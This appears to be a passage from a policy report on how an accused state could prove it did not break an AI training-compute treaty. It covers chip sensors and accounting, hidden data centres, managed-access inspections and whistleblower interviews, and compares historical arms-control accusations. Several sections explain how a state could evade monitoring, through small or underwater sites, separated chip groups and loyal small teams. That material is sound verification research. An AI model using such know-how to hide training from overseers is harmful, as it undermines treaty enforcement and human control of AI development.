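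The rules would have to say whether computation used to write answers during reinforcement learning counts towards the limit, because no sensor can settle that. Suppose B improves an older model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, 80% of which is used to write answers. The run is three times the draft treaty's limit for post-training if everything counts, but lawful, at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, if only the learning counts. Sensors also can't show whether B will later use its chatbot's answers to train another model, since the chips do the same work either way.

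Scientific computing is easier to tell apart from training, but only for some detectors. Gargiulo and Kulp included such work in their examples, as did Rahman and Tajdari, and their classifiers usually recognised it. Kimpson's detector signalled an alarm for 99.8% of the time that his chip did undeclared non-AI work. The alarm was correct, since the work was unlike anything declared, but with such a detector, a scientist at Northgate who started a climate simulation without telling anyone would make B look guilty. B could avoid this by declaring the simulation and having inspectors record it, by running it on ordinary processors, which are much less useful for training, or by showing inspectors the code if it isn't secret.

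The defence ministry's work is the hardest case, because even a 5% share of Northgate, or 1,000 chips, would be enough for the run A alleges. Power sensors seem suited to this case because they don't read any files, but fast measurements can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover models' designs and weights, and even users' text.

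Slower sensors would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with one in 256 of their readings, so the ministry could reasonably insist on a slower probe. The sensor could also analyze its readings inside the building and send out only alarms. Comparing signatures would still be awkward, because inspectors would have to confirm that the ministry wasn't training a model while they recorded its work, and the ministry might not let them see enough to do so.

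Scher and Thiergart instead propose restricting the connections between chips, which requires no access to the code. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other, but their link to the outside is only fast enough for text. The chips can still run a model to answer questions, but they cannot efficiently join a larger training run. At half of peak speed, 128 of Northgate's chips could do only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, which is half the main limit. The ministry could divide its 1,000 chips into eight such groups and keep its work secret.

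B would have had to install these restrictions before April, and inspectors would have had to check that no other cables connected the groups. The restrictions would become less reliable as developers got better at training over slow connections. They would not rule out forbidden post-training of an older model, because a single group could reach the lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in 18 days.

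## Inspections, interviews and the search for hidden data centres

Slow links between Northgate's chips would not stop B from training a model somewhere else. To show that its list of chips is complete, B has to rely mostly on chip sellers, states that look for data centres, inspectors, and its own engineers.

### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers a state's declaration of its nuclear material correct if the state has what it lists and uses it as it says, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

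Checking that a state's declarations are correct is largely bookkeeping. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors then measure it, compare buildings with their plans and keep the sites under surveillance. For a long time, the IAEA could do little to look for undeclared facilities. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, written in about 2004, describes how some states exploited the fact that the agency monitored only declared facilities. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, enter any building on a nuclear site, and take environmental samples elsewhere.

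The agency can therefore conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use if a state has accepted the protocol, but otherwise it can normally conclude this only about the declared material.

An AI inspectorate would lack one of the IAEA's best tools. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, but a finished training run leaves no such residue. However, advanced AI chips should be easier to track from the source than uranium, because very few countries can make them, while many can mine uranium.

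### Following the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company makes the machines that print the chips. Monitors can therefore estimate fairly well how many chips exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends following chips rather than buildings for a similar reason, and the *Summary* of its verification research adds that many data centres do no AI training.

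For B, the account would look like this:

missing chips = chips bought or made − chips found at declared sites − chips resold − chips scrapped

If B has acquired a million chips, the 770 that A's accusation requires are less than 0.08% of them. Public records are far less accurate than that. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and public research has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings.

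Smuggling makes the sellers' records less reliable too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be enough for 180 simultaneous runs like the one A alleges. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes more recent cases. US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

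In cases like these, a physical count would show that the buyer has fewer chips than its account lists, but not where the missing chips went. If they went to B, B's account could still balance, because B never officially bought them. An arbiter therefore has to check the accounts of B's neighbours and trading partners as well.

Governments with access to customer records could do much better than public researchers. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated. The group thinks a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Locating 98.5% of chips might be enough for an agreement meant to prevent such an advantage, but not to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. By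 Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, China has about 1.12 million chips, and 1.5% of those is almost 17,000. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could reach the limit in a day and a half.

### How small a hidden site could be

The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what searchers could find, alongside the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at half of peak speed.

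| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach the limit | If nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | 6 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | Mostly findable, by its large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | Has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

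The training run A alleges would need about 1 MW, so satellites would probably miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Steady power use day and night usually distinguishes a data centre from an office, but not from a cold store, a telephone exchange or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten's sources imply that between 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres use more than 1 MW, so an inspector would have many candidates even before considering other kinds of building.

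Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider this range very uncertain and think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging promising because chips give off so much heat. But they note that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power station, where its electricity use would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart suggest detecting underground construction with existing geophysical methods.

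Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked out whether a thermal satellite could spot 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The warming of the water is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

One estimate is based on a data centre releasing 200 MW of heat into the sea along a site 100 metres wide, with the heat mixing through 10 metres of water. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4 million joules, so any current faster than 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is about how much sea temperatures vary naturally. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, so the satellite would probably detect nothing unusual.

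Teague and colleagues still consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Ships that lay cables and service the site would also be visible from space. Repairs would be less of an obstacle at the scale of A's accusation. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, 770 chips would have one about every three days, and they would fit in a single capsule. But a state hiding so few chips would have little reason to put them underwater, since an ordinary industrial building would be cheaper and easier to maintain.

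### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an arbiter initially thinks there is a probability q that B has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

If q is 20%, an empty search that would have found 90% of such sites reduces the probability to 2.4%, while one that would have found only 10% reduces it to 18%. The arbiter therefore has to ask what size of site the searchers could have found before giving B credit for an empty search.

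Combining search methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent searches that each find half of all hidden sites would together miss only one in eight. But both ordinary and thermal satellites would miss a data centre in a mine, so their combined miss rate could be much higher than if their failures were independent. Customs records, bank transfers and human informants are more useful additions because burying a site deeper doesn't affect them.

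Other states' intelligence agencies would probably do much of the searching. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. This is a problem for B if it is innocent, because A has no reason to publish a search that found nothing. B could ask the arbiter to invite other states with good intelligence services to report searches that found nothing, and to ask A privately what it looked for and didn't find. A might refuse, since the answer would show B what A's satellites can see.

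### How managed access works

When a search does produce a suspicious site, someone has to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for doing this without exposing the host's other secrets. A member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The accuser asks the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for an inspection and specifies the suspected breach. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop it, by a three-quarters majority, if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
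2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It may not refuse the inspection, and the team can monitor vehicles leaving the site.
3. The two sides negotiate what the team may see. The host must let it inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
4. The host may remove sensitive papers, put shrouds over equipment and log off computers.
5. Instead of opening every building, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random. The same can apply to rooms and their contents.
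6. The host may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products.
7. Wherever the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. For example, it could lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The last rule prevents the host from using the other rules as excuses. The host may decide how to protect a secret, but it still has to address the suspicion.

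Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined cheat. The Arms Control Association noted in about 2004 that no state had yet requested a challenge inspection, and none appears to have done so since. States have more experience with routine inspections under other treaties. The parties to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles carried out 851 inspections in 13 years. American inspectors outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory X-rayed the canisters leaving it to check whether they held permitted or banned missiles.

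### Managed access at Northgate

Suppose the AI treaty copied these rules and inspectors arrived at Northgate in late September. They could first check the building against its plans for rooms or power cables that B had not declared. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing this check from the IAEA and preferably starting it during construction. The inspectors would then count the servers. At eight chips per server, Northgate should have 2,500 servers, of which 125 would belong to the defence ministry if its share is 5%.

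B could log off the ministry's computers and cover its screens and labels. It should leave the power and network cables visible, so that inspectors can count the servers and see what connects to what.

Random selection would protect much of the ministry's work, because the ministry would open the signed logs of only the chosen servers. The 770 chips in A's accusation would fill 97 servers. If the run took place in the ministry's share, inspectors who chose two servers at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used for it. The smallest run that could break the limit in one quarter would need 33 servers, and inspectors would have to choose ten to have the same chance of finding it.

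A program in a secure enclave could check the selected logs and report only whether they show forbidden training, which would be the equivalent of limited sampling. The treaty could also forbid inspectors from copying anything else.

If the ministry refused to open even two logs, B would have to offer an alternative, such as showing that the ministry's servers sit in small groups with links too slow for a larger run, or providing readings from the power supply to that part of the building. The chemical model fits less well here, because B would need evidence of how the cables ran in April, such as intact seals or footage from tamper-evident cameras.

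The 108-hour delay is also more dangerous at a data centre than at a chemical plant, because inspectors at the gate would notice a lorry full of servers but not someone deleting files. The logs therefore have to match the commitments B deposited in July, and B has to explain any missing logs.

### Inspectors as spies

B might reasonably suspect that A wants the inspection mainly to spy. Inspectors could photograph equipment, plant listening devices, or learn how many chips the ministry has and how they are connected. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades for similar reasons. Its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, compared the American negotiator to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Such fears are sometimes justified. In 1999, American officials told reporters that US spies had worked within the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

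Treaties deal with this by restricting the inspectors, usually specifying what equipment they may bring, where they may enter the country and who must escort them. IAEA and OPCW inspectors answer to their organisation, not to their own governments, and both organisations guard the raw data. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose that B's representatives accompany inspectors at all times and that B be allowed to examine the inspectors' equipment. A power meter, for instance, could stay on site, where inspectors could read it under supervision.

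Even under escort, an inspector can see how large a covered room is and estimate how much power it uses. Inspectors from neutral countries would worry B less, but they might not know as much about where to look. B could also ask to limit how many challenges A may make each year, so that A can't use accusations to gain access to its military sites.

### What engineers could confirm

Large AI projects employ many people who would know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited in the technical paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. For a hidden site, the useful witnesses might be electricians, security guards, purchasing staff and employees of the companies that supplied the chips.

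Baker and colleagues describe a way for such people to check B's declarations without handing over its secrets:

1. B regularly sends relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a visit doesn't identify a whistleblower.
2. B loads the declarations onto a computer there. These might include training code and a record of how much computing each project received. The verifier takes only a hash, to confirm that B made the same declarations elsewhere.
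3. An employee reads the parts related to their own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
4. The employee can tell the verifier in private whether anything is false. The two sides agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask and what the employee may reveal.

An engineer who worked on Northgate's chatbot in May could confirm how many chips it used without describing the model. After each interview, B could ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. These debriefings would also discourage A from using the interviews to recruit spies.

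The verifier has to make sure B sends the right people. It could compare the names with research publications and social media, ask questions that only someone in that job could answer, and check whether the number of staff is plausible. If B sent impostors, each would be another person who could expose the deception.

### Frightened witnesses and loyal teams

B's government could tell its engineers what to say and threaten their families if they said anything else. Private meetings help. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and money. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. Rewards may tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after a claim has been independently confirmed.

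An honest engineer who is afraid of the government may give short, rehearsed answers and sound evasive, which can make an innocent state look guilty. An arbiter should put more weight on whether several people's accounts agree with each other and with the records than on how evasive one person sounds. Answers to questions about small things, such as which servers broke down in May and who replaced them, are harder to rehearse, and they reveal little about the model.

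A small, carefully chosen team is a more serious problem. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The 1% is made up, and B would choose the people least likely to talk. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might divide up the work so well, and choose such loyal people, that every accomplice could lie successfully.

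The contributor counts come from some of the world's largest projects. A alleges a run on 770 chips, which would probably need far fewer people, and that number could fall further as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing this engineering could also be required to report violations, but a state could remove that behaviour. People would still have to buy the chips, connect the power and replace broken parts, though they might not know what the chips were for. Interviewers should therefore ask them about deliveries and electrical work rather than about AI.

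## What happened when accused states tried to clear themselves

No state has yet had to answer a charge of prohibited AI training, so the closest evidence comes from disputes about weapons. In six well-known cases, the United States accused another state of breaking a disarmament or arms control commitment. Four of the charges were wrong, at least as the United States stated them. One was probably right, and one is still unresolved.

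### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to let inspectors check. In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of still having chemical and biological weapons and making more.

Between 1991 and 1998, UN inspectors in Iraq destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents and 3,000 tons of ingredients (Friend 2003, *After Non-Detection, What?*). Iraq also made a series of supposedly complete declarations, the last about 12,000 pages long. When inspectors returned in late 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, Iraq gave them the names of 83 people who it said had helped to destroy chemical weapons, and it dug up the remains of old bombs.

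Iraq lied for years and hid its entire biological weapons programme until the mid-1990s. *WMD and the United Nations* (Mathews, 2004) credits the inspectors' detective work with uncovering it. A scientist buried blueprints and parts for a uranium centrifuge in his garden on Saddam Hussein's orders.

Iraq did the most damage to its chances of proving its innocence when it secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present or adequate records. It then had to prove which weapons it no longer had. For example, Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix told the Security Council not to assume that they existed, but he could not rule it out. Iraq also offered to test the soil where it said it had dumped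 its anthrax, to show how much it had poured away, but Blix warned that the results would be open to interpretation.

B would be in a similar position if it abandoned a training run and deleted the checkpoints without first depositing a hash or calling in a witness. The deletion might be innocent, but nothing would remain to explain the chip-hours recorded in the accounts.

The Security Council was supposed to judge Iraq's case with the inspectors' help, but the United States had largely made up its mind. Just before inspections resumed, Vice President Dick Cheney called such inspections "at best useless," according to the Arms Control Association. Ifft writes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that the United States promised the inspectors incriminating information but never delivered it, either because it held some back or because it had none. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell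 showed the Council satellite images of "decontamination trucks" at a suspected chemical weapons site. The vehicles, which inspectors had already seen up close, were probably water trucks.

On 19 March 2003, the day before the invasion began, Blix presented his list of the main tasks Iraq still had to complete. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, much as Iraq had said.

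Mathews argues that the inspectors' assessment just before the war was far more accurate than American or British intelligence. David Kay, who led the American search at first, pointed out that nobody had found the people, factories and import records that large stockpiles would have needed. This absence was part of the evidence for Iraq's innocence, but it would be much weaker evidence against a small programme, such as a training run on 770 chips.

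### The Yinhe, 1993

The 1993 charge against China concerned a single ship, the Yinhe. US intelligence officials said the container ship, which had left Dalian on 15 July, was carrying "tens of tons" of chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993) named the chemicals as thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. Secretary of State Warren Christopher publicly vouched for the information, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*.

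China denied the charge, and President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting US congressmen. China at first refused an inspection, saying that the ship was sovereign and that China's word should be enough. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent about three weeks at sea without docking. The Independent reported that China then offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. The two governments eventually agreed to a search led by Saudi officials at the port of Dammam.

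China eventually opened everything on board to inspection. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, describes the search in an oral history excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The search then extended to all the others. The Roanoke Times reported that there were 628 containers and that some held chemicals, though apparently not the ones China was accused of shipping.

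China announced the result while the Americans were still saying the search would take several more days. On 4 September officials of all three governments signed a certificate that the cargo contained no chemical weapons materials. The State Department admitted this publicly and thanked China for its help, but would only call the inconvenience "unfortunate". China demanded an apology and $13 million in damages. The United States refused both, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*.

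Some Americans then changed the accusation. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* quotes officials who still believed the chemicals had been aboard and the crew had unloaded or dumped them. American military attachés had watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in Jakarta, which makes secret unloading there unlikely, but nobody had watched it every minute at sea. In 1997 Robert Einhorn of the State Department made a milder claim to the U.S. Senate, that the goods had been meant for the ship and China had "lucked out". Di Hua, a Stanford researcher, had given a similar account in 1994, saying the chemicals were on the original cargo list but Chinese customs had stopped them.

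Einhorn may well have been right about the plan, but China's denial was about the cargo, and it was true. If inspectors found nothing at Northgate, A could similarly say that B had planned the run there and moved it at the last moment, and B could hardly disprove that by opening the building again.

China also claimed more credit than it had earned. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* describes how Chinese officials used the affair to cast doubt on a separate charge that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan. Opening 628 containers on one ship could not show whether China had sent those parts, and Einhorn told the Senate he was confident that China had made a missile-related transfer. The accuser's mistake about the ship did not make its other charges false, though an arbiter could reasonably give its next unsupported accusation less weight.

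### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small shock of about magnitude 3.5 in the region of Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had detected activity at the site that looked like preparations for a test. US officials suspected that Russia had set off a nuclear explosion less than a year after signing the treaty that bans such explosions.

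Russia said the shock was an undersea earthquake. It did not open the test site to inspectors, but it was lucky that stations in several other countries had recorded the same waves, which gave it evidence it had neither produced nor controlled.

Seismologists compared when the waves reached different stations and placed the source beneath the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. The fastest waves travel at about 8 kilometres per second through the rock below the crust, so for a station in line with both places, the arrival times would differ by about 16 seconds, far more than an ordinary timing error.

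The recorded waves also looked more like those from an earthquake than those from earlier nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly produces compression waves, which arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger sideways waves. Researchers also found that a weaker shock came from about the same place a few hours later, which fits an earthquake and its aftershock.

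The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence and accepted in November that the shock had not been nuclear. This resolution was unusually quick and clear, but it did not establish what Russia had been doing at the test site that August, and American suspicions of very small tests there continued. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the ban as strictly as the United States did.

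A training run produces no seismic waves, so B cannot count on outsiders having recorded anything useful. The closest equivalents to seismic records would be readings held by someone else, such as a grid operator's record of Northgate's power supply or the hashes from a network tap. Except for the grid records, B would have to agree to the collection of these readings before anyone accused it.

### Kumchang-ri, 1999

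North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, and that officials suspected it was for a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium.

North Korea denied the accusation and at one point asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. After months of talks, the two governments agreed in March 1999 on what they called satisfactory access, with a first visit in May and later visits to address concerns about the site's future use. The United States promised large amounts of food aid around the same time but denied that the aid was payment for the visit.

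An American team spent several days at Kumchang-ri and found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels. North Korea never convincingly explained what they were for. The United States was both the accuser and the sole judge, but it still found in North Korea's favour. The State Department announced in June that the site held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, finished or unfinished. It said the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a reactor, though North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes. A second visit in 2000 found nothing to change this assessment.

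North Korea had nine months' public warning before the visit, which was plenty of time to remove equipment. The visit was still persuasive because the finding depended heavily on the shape of the tunnels, and a cavern is much harder to disguise than to empty. Inspectors at Northgate should therefore give more weight to the capacity of the power supply and the layout of the building than to the files they find on the servers.

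The visits cleared only one site, however. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a different route to a bomb, and the 1994 agreement collapsed. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. Anyone who had taken the empty tunnels as proof that North Korea had no secret nuclear sites would have been misled.

### The 9M729 missile, 2019

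The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

In January 2019 Russia invited journalists and foreign military attachés to a hall near Moscow to see the missile's launcher and canister. An officer said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and most of its allies did not attend.

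They would have learned little by going. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its normal mode before running out of fuel. They could not have told from a closed canister how much fuel the missile carried or how quickly its engine burned it. Opening the missile and measuring its tank would have helped, but Russia would also have had to show that this was the model it had tested. It published no flight records that could settle either point.

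The United States based its case on flight tests. US intelligence said Russia first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested the same missile at shorter range from a mobile launcher. The United States published few details but shared more with its NATO allies, who endorsed the charge in December 2018.

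No neutral judge was available, because the treaty's commission consisted of the parties, and its meetings had not resolved the dispute. The United States demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles and their launchers, so by 2019 hardly any display could have satisfied it. The United States left the treaty that August.

Ukraine said in 2025 that Russia had been firing 9M729s at it and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, and Russia had not extended the missile's range since 2019, the missile in the hall could fly more than twice as far as the officer claimed, and the Americans were right to give the display so little weight. B would have a similar problem if it answered A by demonstrating a finished model, because watching the model answer questions would not show visitors how many FLOP were used to train it.

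### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

The most recent case has the least evidence. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the UN Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said on 17 February that the explosion occurred at 9:18 GMT with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Yeaw also claimed China had used decoupling to hide the test.

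Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, so that the blast pushes less violently on the surrounding rock and the seismic waves are weaker. A standard formula, based on Soviet tests in hard rock, gives a rough idea of how much this could hide. With the yield Y in thousands of tonnes of TNT, the magnitude of an ordinary underground explosion is about:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

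For a magnitude of 2.75, the formula gives a yield of about 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. A well-designed cavity might hide an explosion up to about 70 times larger, or almost 400 tonnes. The formula is unreliable for explosions this small, but the signal is compatible with a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes, and equally with a tiny earthquake.

China based its defence on evidence from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the test ban treaty, which runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of the accusation, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. His *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) also says that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Five days later the Chinese ambassador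 in Vienna, Li Song, cited the finding as proof that the charge was "completely groundless". *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests.

Li left out the limit on what the network could detect. In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd (2026) said the network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from its data alone. The two statements are consistent, but the second is much less helpful to China. If the alleged explosion was below 500 tonnes, the network's failure to identify one is weak evidence that none took place.

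The location offers China a little more support. The estimated positions are about 59 kilometres apart, and the Deep Cuts Commission puts both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of China's old test site at Lop Nur. A similar distance helped clear Russia in 1997. However, estimated positions can be far off for an event this weak.

Li's reply offered no records from Lop Nur and no visit. The treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more states, including China and the United States, to ratify it. The two countries could still arrange a visit between themselves, as the United States and North Korea did, but it would come very late. Argon-37, one of the gases inspectors would look for, has a half-life of 35 days. Nearly 59 half-lives had passed by the time of the accusation, so practically none would be left. Inspectors might still find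 a cavity or longer-lived debris if they knew where to drill.

PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks the American conclusion probably rests on good intelligence, since authorised members of Congress have not disputed it. That is weak support, because many members accepted the faulty intelligence on Iraq. The institute also concludes that the delay and the lack of inspections make it hard to settle the dispute objectively for either side.

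The United States and China have quietly discussed China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a September Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the accusation against China. Knowing better what a decoupled explosion looks like could help with the next dispute, but it may not settle this one if the 2020 recordings are too faint to compare.

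### What changed minds

| Case | Was the charge right? | What had the accuser agreed to beforehand? | What evidence mattered most? | Did the accuser accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Not about stockpiles in 2003 | No test that the United States treated as binding | A search of the whole country after the invasion | Yes, after the war |
| Yinhe | Not about the cargo | A joint search of the ship | The opened containers | Yes, without an apology |
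| Novaya Zemlya | Not about the seismic event | Nothing | Seismic records from other countries | Yes, in under three months |
| Kumchang-ri | Not about this site | The terms of access | The size and layout of the tunnels | Yes, for this site |
| 9M729 | Probably | Nothing short of destroying the missiles | Intelligence on flight tests | No |
| 2020 test | Unknown | Nothing | None has been decisive | No |

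The accused state's own statements did not persuade the United States in any of these cases. The evidence that did persuade it would have been hard for a guilty state to prepare, such as waves recorded abroad or a tunnel too small for a reactor. The Yinhe's containers are a weaker example because a guilty crew might have thrown the chemicals overboard, and some American officials remained unconvinced for this reason.

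Access alone did not clear Iraq. By early 2003 inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, and what they reported was largely correct. But they were searching all of Iraq for anything forbidden, and trying to reconstruct what it had done with particular bombs more than a decade earlier. At Dammam and Kumchang-ri, the question was whether a particular thing was in a particular place. B would therefore do well to get A's accusation in writing, with the building, dates and number of FLOP, before offering anything.

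It is less clear how much a prior agreement helps. The terms for Kumchang-ri gave the American team the access it wanted and made it awkward for Washington to reject the result. The Yinhe agreement led to a signed certificate, but officials still moved to a new version of the charge. The CIA changed its view on Novaya Zemlya without a prior agreement. An agreement probably matters most when the accuser does not want to accept the answer. It would be most useful if it stated which findings would end the accusation, but neither the Yinhe nor the Kumchang-ri agreement appears to have done so.

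Even a cleared state should expect only a narrow acknowledgement. Ifft argues that an international body can often tell that a state has broken the rules but should be careful about certifying that it has kept them, since inspectors may have missed a site or arrived at the wrong time. The body can still report that it found no evidence of the alleged breach, which makes it, in his phrase, a "witness for the defense". He thinks that after Iraq most of the world would trust a respected international body over any single government. This is another reason for B to want a third party, even if A remains unconvinced.

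### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

The accuser eventually accepted the evidence in all four cases where the charge was wrong, but in Iraq's case only after a war. If Iraq counts as a failure, the success rate is three in four. Even if these cases were a random sample of false accusations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

These cases are not a random sample, because they are famous and disputes become famous partly by going badly. Ifft notes that the commissions set up under several American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties handled compliance questions in secret and were generally effective, so many successful clearances may never have reached the newspapers. The United States is also the accuser in every case, and other governments might be easier or harder to persuade.

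Politics may explain these outcomes as much as the evidence does, because an accuser that wants an agreement to survive may need less convincing. In 1997 the Clinton administration wanted the Senate to approve the test ban treaty, and a Russian violation would have made that harder. It also wanted to save its 1994 agreement with North Korea. The Bush administration, by contrast, was preparing for war with Iraq. Three months before Russia displayed its canister, the Trump administration had announced that it would leave the missile treaty.

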